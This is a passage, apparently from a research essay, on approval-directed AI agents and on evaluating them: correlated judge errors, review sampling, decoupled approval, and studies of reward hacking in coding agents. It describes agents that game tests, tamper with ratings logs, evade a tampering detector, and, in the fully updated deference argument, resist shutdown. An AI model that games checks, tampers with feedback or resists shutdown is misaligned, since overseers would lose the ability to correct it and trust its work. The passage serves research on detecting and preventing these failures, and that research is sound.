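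Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine model judges from seven families with the majority verdict of 100 people on each of 1,000 items about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. An agent that treated the judges as independent would therefore underestimate the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong by a factor of several hundred.

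Choosing one judge per family made the panel slightly less independent, equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step had a similar effect. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This favours human raters, but the comparison treats the majority human answer as the truth, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. Quick raters pass those same mistakes on to an approval-directed agent's model.

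More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Correlation can also understate the danger. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. If the third model is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three fail together one time in four.

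Chen then ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few of the failures might be due to errors in the answer key or the grading. Even so, a $J_{\text{eff}}$ computed from correlations is better treated as an upper limit on the protection an ensemble gives.

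### Careful ratings as an outside reference

Careful ratings supply the outside reference that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires, provided they cover actions that the agent's search picked. The raters' own noise looks like shared error in the ensemble, but using two raters can solve this. For each action, the designer subtracts each rater's verdict from the ensemble's mean score to get two gaps. The covariance between the two sets of gaps leaves out the raters' noise if their mistakes are independent. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true error variance of 0.625, a single noisy reference gave estimates as high as 1.626, while two references gave 0.623.

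The method needs raters who don't share mistakes with each other or with the ensemble. Two learned models from different families did badly as references, and their scores for open-ended responses had a correlation of −0.21. Careful people working separately, or one person combined with one exact test, are more promising.

Guaranteeing a limit on shared error takes much more data than estimating the error. With 80 pairs of candidates, Afrin and Shihab's guarantee adds about 0.61 for sampling error to a typical estimated variance of 0.017, which makes it useless. They calculate that a useful guarantee would take around 100,000 pairs. A designer can still learn something practical from far less data by measuring the average overstatement directly. If the gaps between score and careful verdict have a standard deviation of 2 points, rating 200 of the agent's chosen actions gives that average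 with a standard error of about 0.14. This would expose a common fault, such as a general tendency to overrate neat patches, but 200 ratings would usually miss a fault that affects one action in a thousand.

### Evaluators of different kinds

Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make them worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Using judges from different companies did not achieve this. A better way is to choose evaluators whose mistakes have different causes. The script that compares a patch with a calendar for every month up to 2400 may contain a bug, but its result doesn't depend on how tidy the code is.

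Averaging such an evaluator's score with the others can lose the information it adds. Suppose five approval models give the neat patch 9 and the plain fix 7, and the script gives them 1 and 10. The neat patch averages 7.7 and the plain fix 7.5, so the neat patch still ranks first. The script's result should instead be able to block the patch or send it to a reviewer. This works well for properties that somebody can test, but most of what people approve of in an essay or a business plan has no such test.

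### Retraining on discovered failures

Once careful raters have found that the ensemble overrates test-copying patches, developers can add those verdicts to the training data. That fixes the known fault but also changes which fault the search will find next. The agent might stop writing a special case for February 2024 and submit a small lookup table instead, and if nobody has rated lookup tables carefully, all the retrained models may score it highly.

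Wahi describes such cycles, in which repairing an evaluator changes what later optimization exploits. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no better at identifying defects. Penalizing that vocabulary would remove one way to get a high score but would not enable the judge to recognize a good explanation.

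Developers who review only the actions on which the models disagree will find errors made by individual models but seldom see errors the models share. In a small trial, Afrin and Shihab trained a language model on either high-disagreement prompts or random ones. The score from a separate judge was 0.023 higher with high-disagreement prompts, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three training runs per method are too few to show whether choosing high-disagreement prompts helps.

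### Reviewing a random share of actions

Random review doesn't use the approval model to decide what to check, so a confident error is as likely to reach a reviewer as any other action. The difficulty is the number of reviews. If a fraction $p$ of actions are failures and reviewers recognize every one they see, the number of reviews that gives a 95% chance of catching at least one is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac3p$$

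For a failure that occurs once in a thousand actions, $n$ is 2,995. Suppose a coding agent submits 500 patches a day.

| Share reviewed | Reviews per day | Days until a 95% chance of a catch | Bad patches submitted for review or use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 300 | 150 |
| 10% | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 100% | 500 | 6 | 3 |

When reviewers check a random 2% of patches, the agent produces on average 50 bad patches for each one they see. When they check 10%, it produces 10. A rarer failure takes longer to find, but the ratio stays the same. Random review therefore works well for finding a fault that repeats and does modest harm each time, but it helps little against one that does all its damage the first time.

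The calculation also assumes attentive reviewers. If they recognize 80% of bad patches, they need about 3,740 reviews. If they do no better than the people in Anthropic's commissioned test, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, they need about 22,000, so a few slow reviews are more useful than many routine ones.

Designers can reduce the number of reviews needed to catch a failure by reviewing suspicious actions more often. Suppose the overall failure rate is 0.1%, and the 5% of patches whose scores exceed the alternatives' by the widest margin contain 60% of the failures. The failure rate in that group is then 1.2%, and reviewing 249 of its patches gives a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Designers still have to review some of the remaining patches at random, because those contain the other 40% of failures. Without these reviews, a designer who guessed wrongly about what looks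 suspicious would never find out.

### Consulting the overseer when the stakes are high

For actions that could do serious harm the first time they are taken, the designer can follow Christiano's Arbital essay and make the agent consult the overseer even when it is sure of the answer and asking isn't worthwhile under the value formula. In Christiano's scheme, this requirement comes from Hugh's ratings, which Hugh chooses partly to keep the system robust. He would give a low rating to any high-stakes action that Arthur took alone, even if it turned out well.

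This works if Arthur predicts those ratings correctly. A learned approval model could be as confidently wrong about whether Hugh wants to be consulted as about anything else. A fixed rule in the software that carries out the agent's actions is safer. It could require a person's approval for deleting data, spending money or changing access rights, whatever the approval model's score or uncertainty.

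The random reviews help the designer decide where such a rule is worthwhile. Suppose the designer estimates from them that the agent is confidently wrong about one action in a thousand. Suppose also that a careful reviewer would catch 80% of these mistakes, and that each review is as bad as losing 0.1 rating points. Consulting the reviewer is then worthwhile when a mistake would lose more than $0.1/(0.001\times0.8)=125$ points. No mistake can lose that many points on a scale from 1 to 10, so the designer has to judge the stakes separately from the ratings. Deleting a customer's only database is plainly serious enough to justify a review, unlike naming a variable badly.

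A rule based on stakes can also miss harm that builds up in small steps. If the software asks for approval only when a command deletes more than 100 files, an agent that deletes 50 at a time never triggers a request, even if nothing in its training rewarded avoiding one. The limit should apply to the total number of files deleted over a task or a day.

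## Using the overseer's answer

An agent that asks for a rating still has to work out what the answer implies about idealized approval. A rater who answers as hastily as before may repeat the error that the question was meant to expose.

### Asking the same hurried rater again

Suppose the neat patch's score of 9 came from one hurried rater. The agent is unsure about it and asks the same person again, who gives another 9, and then a third. The agent treats the ratings as independent, so it believes that the average of $n$ ratings has an error variance of $12/n$. With the earlier prior (mean 5, variance 4), the weight on the average and the resulting posterior are

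$$k_n=\frac{4}{4+12/n}=\frac{n}{n+3},\qquad \mathbb{E}[V]=5+\frac{4n}{n+3},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[V]=\frac{12}{n+3}$$

The plain fix stays at 6.6. The last column below shows what the agent thinks an exact review of the neat patch would be worth.

| Ratings of 9 | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Estimated value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 0.62 |
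| 3 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 8.6 | 0.4 | under 0.001 |

The patches tie after two ratings, and the agent submits the neat patch after three, although it has learned nothing new about that patch. A penalty of half the variance only delays this until the fourth rating. The agent also no longer values a careful review, because it treats the question as settled by the repeated 9s.

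A better observation model splits the error into a part that the rater repeats every time and a part that varies between attempts. If the repeated part has a variance of 11 and the varying part has a variance of 1, the weight becomes $4/(15+1/n)$. Three ratings then give a posterior mean of 6.04, and no number of ratings can raise it above 6.07. To fit this model, the designer has to record who gave each rating and have some raters judge the same patches twice. Close agreement between a rater's two quick ratings shows only that the varying part is small. Measuring the repeated part still requires careful ratings.

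### What makes an answer informative

A second answer helps if its error has a different cause from the first answer's error. More time helps a rater who was only in a hurry. A rater who can see only that the test passed may learn little from an extra hour and needs different information, such as the patch's output for February 2028. If the rater likes short patches, the agent may need a different evaluator, such as the calendar script.

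Suppose a reviewer tries 2028 and gives the neat patch a 4, with an independent error variance of 1. Combined with one quick 9, this score lowers the posterior mean to 4.5. An agent that had wrongly counted thirty quick 9s as independent would lower it only to 7.4 and would still submit the patch, because the miscounted 9s would outweigh the reviewer's 4.

Even a faultless answer may reveal little if the question is poor. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an agent that has to infer which of two goals a person has from one action. Suppose that $k$ actions are best under the true goal, that all of them are also among the $m$ best actions under the rival goal, and that the person picks at random among the best. If the agent first gives the true goal probability $b$, Bayes' rule gives

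$$P(\text{true goal}\mid\text{action})=\frac{bm}{bm+(1-b)k}$$

The agent's belief in the true goal stays below 1 even though the person makes no mistakes. Suppose a reviewer is choosing between a plain fix and a neat patch, and wants code that works in every year, which only the plain fix provides. The agent thinks it equally likely that the reviewer just wants the code to pass the test, which both do. If the reviewer picks the plain fix, the agent's belief in the true goal rises only from one half to two thirds. Asking whether the neat patch is acceptable would settle the matter, because only a reviewer who just wants the test to pass would say yes.

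### Choosing questions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) automates the search for such questions. It builds on inverse reward design, which treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants. In the paper's example, Alice wants a cheap flight, but she would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. Her reward function penalizes only price and stopovers. It leads to the right flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. The method then has her choose between two reward functions, one that leads to a \$6 overnight flight and one that leads to an \$8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but choosing the second reward function shows that she prefers not to fly overnight.

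The method selects the set of reward functions $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest expected information gain:

$$I(\mathcal{Q})=H(w\mid\mathcal{Q},D)-\mathbb{E}_{r^{*}}\big[H(w\mid\mathcal{Q},r^{*})\big]$$

Here $w$ is Alice's answer, $D$ is her earlier answers, $r^{*}$ is what she truly wants, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the agent can't predict her answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew what she wanted, so the agent gains nothing by asking a question that Alice would answer by tossing a coin. It also gains nothing by asking a rater who is certain to say 9.

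Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated people, on flights described by 20 features and on a small grid containing 20 objects. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Actively chosen questions did substantially better than random ones. Building a question by adding one reward function at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) uses another method that needs little computation, which starts each option from random weights and adjusts them to increase the information gain.

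A less prominent result matters more for approval models. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the agent assumed that it didn't, the answers made the agent confident while its decisions stayed poor. Information gain measures how much an answer would narrow the agent's beliefs, and if the agent's model is wrong, those beliefs can narrow towards a wrong conclusion. The simulated people also made errors at exactly the rate the agent assumed, which real reviewers won't do. Like the original method, this one can't learn about features that are absent from training.

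### Asking about actions nobody has taken

An agent can cover some of those missing cases by inventing them. ReQueST, a method from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first learns a simulator of the environment. It then composes imaginary behaviour and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It chooses what to show in four ways, looking for behaviour

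- on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
- with the highest predicted reward
- with the lowest predicted reward
- least like anything the user has already labelled.

Asking about the behaviour with the highest predicted reward is the most useful of these methods for finding errors the models share, which a search for disagreement misses. The reviewer still has to judge that behaviour carefully. Reddy and colleagues also search for unfamiliar behaviour, partly because uncertainty estimates are inaccurate early in training.

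In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap, which lay in a corner it rarely visited during training. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state without the agent going there, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Methods that asked only about behaviour in the real training environment learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed this task so that imaginary situations would help. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when it showed only behaviour that was possible according to the simulator. The simulated users always labelled correctly, so these experiments test only the choice of questions.

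Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with paid human contractors. The contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D world to provide data for the simulator, and 10 hours drawing curves to rate imagined videos. The second round of ratings covered behaviour that the first reward model scored very high or very low. The agent learned to collect two of three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls off a cliff than training with standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining falls were by contractors exploring the world.

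A coding agent has an easier job because it can run a patch in an isolated copy of the program without learning a simulator. If an agent relies on a learned simulator, a rater may approve a simulated video that leaves out the harm the real action would do.

### When the agent influences the answer

An agent that words its own questions might ask, "Does this short patch make the failing test pass?" The honest answer is yes, and it says nothing about other years. If the agent has a correct observation model, it can't expect to benefit from such wording, because

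$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathbb{E}[V\mid D,y]\big]=\mathbb{E}[V\mid D]$$

On average, the system's estimate of considered approval is the same after the overseer answers as before. A high rating is therefore weak evidence if the question made it almost certain.

The protection fails if the observation model doesn't account for how the question is worded. If a leading question adds 2 points to the rating and the agent gives ratings a weight of 0.25, its estimate rises by an unwarranted half point, which closes most of the gap between the two patches. This can happen without the agent planning it, because training that rewards approved patches will reinforce whatever wording tends to precede approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a more serious version, in which an assistant trained on user satisfaction learns to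 make its user easier to satisfy.

Selecting among answers has a similar effect. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a bad patch and one approval is enough to submit it, an agent that can ask five independent reviewers will get the patch approved 67% of the time. The designer can prevent this by recording every answer and counting the rejections. Having a separate program choose the questions by their information value also helps, as does using a fixed form that always shows the reviewer the patch's output on untested inputs.

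### Decoupled approval

An action can also interfere with the system that records ratings. Suppose a coding agent can edit the ratings log to add 10 points to the next rating, whichever action that rating is for. Honest work deserves a 7 and editing the log deserves a 2, but in ordinary training the agent receives 7 for the work and 12 for the edit, so it learns to edit the log.

Uesato and colleagues prevent this by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent takes one, the overseer rates the other, and training uses the rating to adjust only the rated action. If the policy chooses honest work and editing equally often, the log is inflated for half the ratings of each. This raises both average ratings by 5 points, to 12 for honest work and 7 for editing, so the agent learns to do the work.

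The proof has the same structure. Let $a$ be the action taken, $k$ the action rated and $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval in situation $s$. Taking $a$ leads to a new situation $s'$, which adds a distortion $c_{s'}$ to whatever rating comes in. The average change to the policy is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

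The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction that makes action $k$ more likely. It averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1, so the last term vanishes. The two expectations can be separated only because $a$ and $k$ are independent.

The researchers tested the method in a 3D world where an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks encodes its feedback. The agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. They used two standard training algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

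| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
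| Rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental contact. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval of single steps, which removes the incentive to set up tampering in advance. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. The detector had worked well on agents that weren't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

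These results used a simulated approver that was accurate by design, and the method doesn't correct a rater's own mistakes. A hurried rater gives the neat patch a 9 whether or not the agent has submitted it, so decoupled training reinforces it as strongly as ordinary training would. The method also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings the overseer gives when asked about those same actions. For example, an agent might add a note to the project's style guide that recommends such notes and short special cases, and raters who read it would then favour both. It is also unknown whether a trained agent would tamper in situations unlike its training. Actions the agent hasn't taken can also be harder to rate, because the overseer has to imagine their effects.

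### Fully updated deference

Uesato and colleagues point out that uncertainty can also discourage tampering, because an agent that wants to learn from its overseer needs honest feedback. The incentive to defer in the off-switch game works the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this incentive disappears once the agent has learned everything it expects to learn, a problem he calls fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a reply from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI. CHAI is Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which wants to build AI systems that are uncertain about human preferences.

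The argument starts with an agent that has several candidate accounts of what people want and treats human behaviour as evidence about which is correct. If people try to switch it off, it infers that its current plan is probably bad and that letting them do so is better than continuing. But it could also keep running, learn what it can from watching people, and then act on its improved estimate. If it is more capable than the people, it will expect this to go better than being switched off. Once it has nothing left to learn, any remaining uncertainty averages out to a single fixed value function, and it has no more reason to defer than if its designers had given it that function at the start. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can act on the better estimate later.

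This matters only if the final estimate is wrong. People would want to switch the agent off because they think its estimate is wrong, but an agent with a faulty prior or observation model has already taken their objection into account and discounted it. Astral Codex Ten caricatures the result as an AI that makes paperclips in its best guess at humanity's favourite colour. Such an AI would use people's answers about colour, but it could not learn from any answer that they don't want paperclips.

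### Obedience under a wrong model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot's deference changes as it learns. The robot takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. It infers what the person wants and decides whether to obey. They prove that a robot with a correct model that acts on its posterior mean estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best choice. A robot with a correct model should therefore defer less as it learns, but this becomes dangerous when the model is wrong.

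In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with exactly the right features and still did well in the long run. A coding agent that cannot represent "works in other years" would have a similar problem to the first robot. When reviewers reject tidy patches that pass the test, it can only conclude that they are careless, and it learns to overrule them.

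Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders regardless of its own estimate of what is best. For each order, it checks whether the preferences that best explain that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If its list of features is complete, the action should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, a test over ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features without worsening the others' results in the long run. The test uses the best-fitting preferences rather than the posterior mean, which a strong prior can pull away from the order. Using the best fit also means that the robot's actions don't change if it misjudges how error-prone the person is.

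Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that other faults survive both learning and this test. In his example, a programming mistake has a 10% chance of reversing a sign in the agent's reward function. One action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty agent values the first action at $2+52\theta$, so it takes that action whatever it learns about $\theta$ and ignores an order to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases, and they can never gain more than 2.

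If the agent's software forces it to obey a shutdown order, the person can earn 0.9 on average. That advantage disappears if the agent can take a route on which nobody can give the order. Carey also describes an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time. He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that still works when the prior or reward function is wrong, and that the agent should have no incentive to remove it.

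### Replies to the objection

Defenders of uncertainty answer that the argument confuses two problems. If the true values are among the candidates and the agent interprets people correctly, a fully updated agent that refuses to be switched off is right by the people's own standards. Otherwise, if the true values are missing, the problem is a wrong prior, which would damage almost any design. Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, and that models of human error could improve as fast as AI does until then.

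The first reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up what made uncertainty attractive as a safeguard. People who worry about deference mostly expect the prior to be wrong somewhere, and they want an agent that accepts correction anyway. That expectation is reasonable for approval models, since quick ratings can't reveal the raters' systematic errors. The second reply is a fair argument for using uncertainty while agents still have much to learn, provided that another safeguard replaces it later.

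### Agents that choose one action at a time

Christiano calls approval-directed and similar agents "act-based", because they follow the overseer's preferences about what to do now instead of pursuing a long-term goal. He argued that they tolerate many errors. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that a user won't approve of being killed or manipulated. An agent that gets these predictions roughly right will ask for guidance, and the answers will gradually correct its other mistakes.

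According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a model of a person might learn the wrong generalization. For example, it might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but fill in values or beliefs slightly different from theirs. The model could then predict approval for a disastrous action because that action scored best by this standard. Christiano was unconvinced. He said any human would find this prediction comically bad, so the problem depends on how hard it is for a machine to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. Ryan Carey replied that Christiano's optimism seems justified for actions like those people normally take, but that an agent searching for the highest predicted approval could still find catastrophic exceptions.

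Carey's distinction seems right, and it makes the disagreement about search pressure, since a search through millions of candidates needs to find only one such exception.

The part of Yudkowsky's objection about resisting shutdown applies less to an agent that only picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It has no later goal to protect, so it doesn't gain by staying on to pursue a better estimate. It would resist only if it predicted that the overseer would approve of resisting. It can also keep consulting the overseer after its uncertainty is gone, as long as it predicts a higher rating for consulting than for acting alone. For example, Christiano advises that Hugh, the overseer, should reward consultation even when Arthur, the agent, is sure.

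The rest of the objection applies in full. An agent that defers only because a review might teach it something will stop deferring once it thinks it has nothing to learn. Missing features and reversed signs can corrupt a prediction about one action as easily as a long-term plan. They can also corrupt the prediction that the overseer wants to be consulted. A single approved action can also have large effects. If the agent starts another program that pursues a goal of its own, that program may have a strong incentive to avoid being switched off.

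## Testing whether uncertainty reduces gaming

The experiments described so far don't directly test whether uncertainty reduces gaming. Coste and colleagues tested the variance penalty without careful human verdicts, and Xu and colleagues tested queries without measuring gaming. A direct test would have agents search for highly rated actions, let some of them ask for a verdict before choosing, and count how often each agent chooses an action that careful reviewers reject.

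### Five agents with the same candidates

Suppose a designer collects several hundred bugs like the February one. For each bug, a language model writes 1,000 candidate patches, and five approval models trained on quick ratings score them. Five agents then choose from the same candidates.

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Score maximizer | Highest score from one approval model |
| Ensemble mean | Highest average score from all five models |
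| Variance penalty | Highest average score minus a multiple of the variance |
| Ask when uncertain | Ensemble mean, with a review on the 10% of bugs where the models disagree most about the two leading patches |
| Ask at random | Ensemble mean, with a review on a random 10% of bugs |

In a review, a person rates the two leading patches. The agent submits the better one, or leaves the bug to a programmer if both are bad.

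The ensemble mean differs from the score maximizer only in averaging out individual models' mistakes. The designer should run the score maximizer with each of the five models in turn, so that one unusually good or bad model doesn't decide the comparison. The variance penalty uses the same five scores as the mean, so any difference between those two agents comes from acting on disagreement among the models. Ask-at-random adds reviews to the ensemble mean without using uncertainty to place them, so comparing those two agents shows the effect of the reviews alone. Ask-when-uncertain gets the same number of reviews from the same people, so any advantage over ask-at-random comes from using the uncertainty estimate to place the reviews.

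Suppose using the ensemble mean leads to gaming on 20% of bugs, and a review prevents gaming 80% of the time. Reviewing a random tenth of the bugs would lower the gaming rate to 18.4%. If the most uncertain tenth contains 40% of the gaming, reviewing that tenth instead would lower the rate to 13.6%. But if errors shared across the ensemble make bad patches look certain, that tenth might contain only 5% of the gaming, and reviewing it would lower the rate only to 19.2%, which is worse than random review.

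Random questions can be hard to beat. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared ways of choosing questions in a simulated human–robot system. Reaching a 10% error rate in predicting preferences took about 958 random questions, 563 questions chosen for their information value, or 413 chosen by a third rule. The information-based rule lost its advantage as the number of dimensions increased, and it needed more questions than random choice at the highest number tested. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with agents that never ask and agents that always ask. An agent that always asks would be a useful sixth entry here, because it shows how much gaming the reviewers could prevent with unlimited time.

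### Several levels of search pressure

Each agent should choose three times, from 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. With few candidates, there may be too little gaming for caution to prevent. Wahi cites a bound that helps to space the levels. Choosing the best of $n$ candidates can move the distribution of submitted patches away from the generator's usual output by a KL divergence of at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

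which is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase therefore adds a similar amount of room for the search. The result to look for is whether gaming rises more slowly with search for ask-when-uncertain than for ask-at-random.

Other kinds of effort can also increase gaming, though less predictably. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) let coding agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests. On average across models, this raised legitimate success from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) varied how much models could reason before acting. All six models compared gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed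 less at high effort in at least one setting. The number of candidates is therefore a better variable to start with in a controlled test.

### What to count

A held-out careful rating stands in for idealized approval. The reviewers might have three hours and a script that tries other dates. They shouldn't know a patch's score or which agent chose it, and they shouldn't be the people who answer the agents' questions. They need to rate only patches that at least one agent submits. Wahi recommends that a study state exactly what its independent rating measures, because nobody observes true reward directly.

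The designer also has to separate gaming from ordinary failure. One way is to count a submission as gaming if the agent's model or ensemble predicted a rating of at least 7, before any penalty, but the careful rating is below 4. Some candidates will meet this definition by chance, so the designer should also measure how often a randomly picked candidate does. The increase above that rate is due to the search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use a similar control in a setting where a model sorts a user's email. They measure how much more often the model hides a message recommending a rival email assistant than one recommending a rival Slack assistant.

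For every agent and search level, the report should give the rates of gaming, success, ordinary failure and handing over, and the share of bugs on which the agent asked. An agent that never submits a patch never games, and one that asks about everything may game very little but ask too often to be practical. Wahi also advises reporting the optimized score and the independent rating separately, because a constant offset widens the gap between them without changing any of the agent's choices.

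### How many runs are enough

An agent can game occasionally and still show no gaming in 100 runs. If it games 3% of the time, the chance of this is about 5%, since $0.97^{100}=0.048$. The $3/p$ rule for random reviews also applies here, so ruling out a rate above 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without gaming. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks don't count towards this total because the runs have to be independent.

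Comparing two agents takes more data, but testing both on the same bugs and candidates greatly reduces the amount needed. In the example above, the designer wants to distinguish a gaming rate of 13.6% from one of 18.4%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 900 bugs per agent if each agent gets separate bugs, but about 230 in total if they share them, because the two asking agents can differ only where at least one of them asked.

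### Giving agents a way to report a problem

The closest published tests compare agents with and without a way to report problems. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which reject valid solutions. The problems come from the *EvilGenie* benchmark (2025), where reward hacking was far more common on these nine than on the 145 problems with sound tests.

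Eight frontier models attempted each problem five times in each of four conditions, for 360 attempts per condition. In two conditions, the agent had a tool for reporting a suspected fault to an independent authority. In two, it had a written policy that prohibited hard-coding outputs and editing tests. An attempt counted as hacking if a model judge found a hard-coded answer in the submitted code or if an automatic check found an edited test file.

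| Condition | Attempts with hacking | Attempts with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | – |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The agents solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both (95% interval for the change, −5.4 to +9.2 percentage points), so they did not reduce hacking by giving up. The tool alone reduced the odds of hacking by a factor of 2.1, the policy alone by 4.1, and the two together by 9.2. The separate factors multiply to 8.8, close to the combined factor, so each measure seems to have helped about as much with the other as without it.

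Only 2 of the 154 attempts with a report also involved hacking, but many of the agents that filed reports might have behaved well anyway. With the tool alone, agents filed reports in 16.4% of attempts, and hacking fell by 8.6 percentage points. If the tool reduced hacking only through reporting, about half of those reports replaced a hack. Adding the tool to the policy lowered hacking by 4.4 points, with reports in 26.4% of attempts, so under the same assumption about one in six reports replaced a hack. The other reports were still useful, since 153 of the 154 correctly identified the fault.

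Six of the eight models never hacked when they had both measures. Each made only 45 attempts in that condition, so even if the attempts were independent, a model's true rate could be as high as 6%. If repeated attempts at a problem always ended the same way, each model would have only nine independent observations, and its true rate could be as high as 28%. The two Gemini models still hacked in 21% of attempts, down from 40%. When given either measure alone, one of them hacked more than at baseline.

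The definition of hacking also affects the totals. In 70 of the 193 hacks across the four conditions, the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct solution. A careful reviewer might well object to the edit, but would probably rate those attempts above a hard-coded answer. For an approval-directed agent, the reviewer's rating should decide whether these attempts count as gaming.

Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test on 349 software repair tasks. They changed the tests to contradict the task description, so any agent that passed must have violated the description, and no judge was needed to identify cheating. When agents could flag a task for human intervention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. The option slightly lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where stopping was unnecessary.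 Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that letting a model stop substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

These studies are good evidence that agents game less when they have an acceptable alternative. They don't show whether an uncertainty estimate helps, because the agents decided for themselves when to report or stop, and no comparison agent did so at random. Gomez's agents were also told that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so part of the tool's effect may come from that instruction. Finally, the agents exploited explicit tests and scoring rules rather than a learned approval model, and an agent that stops or files a report does not receive a verdict on a proposed action.

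### The Camera Dropbox experiments

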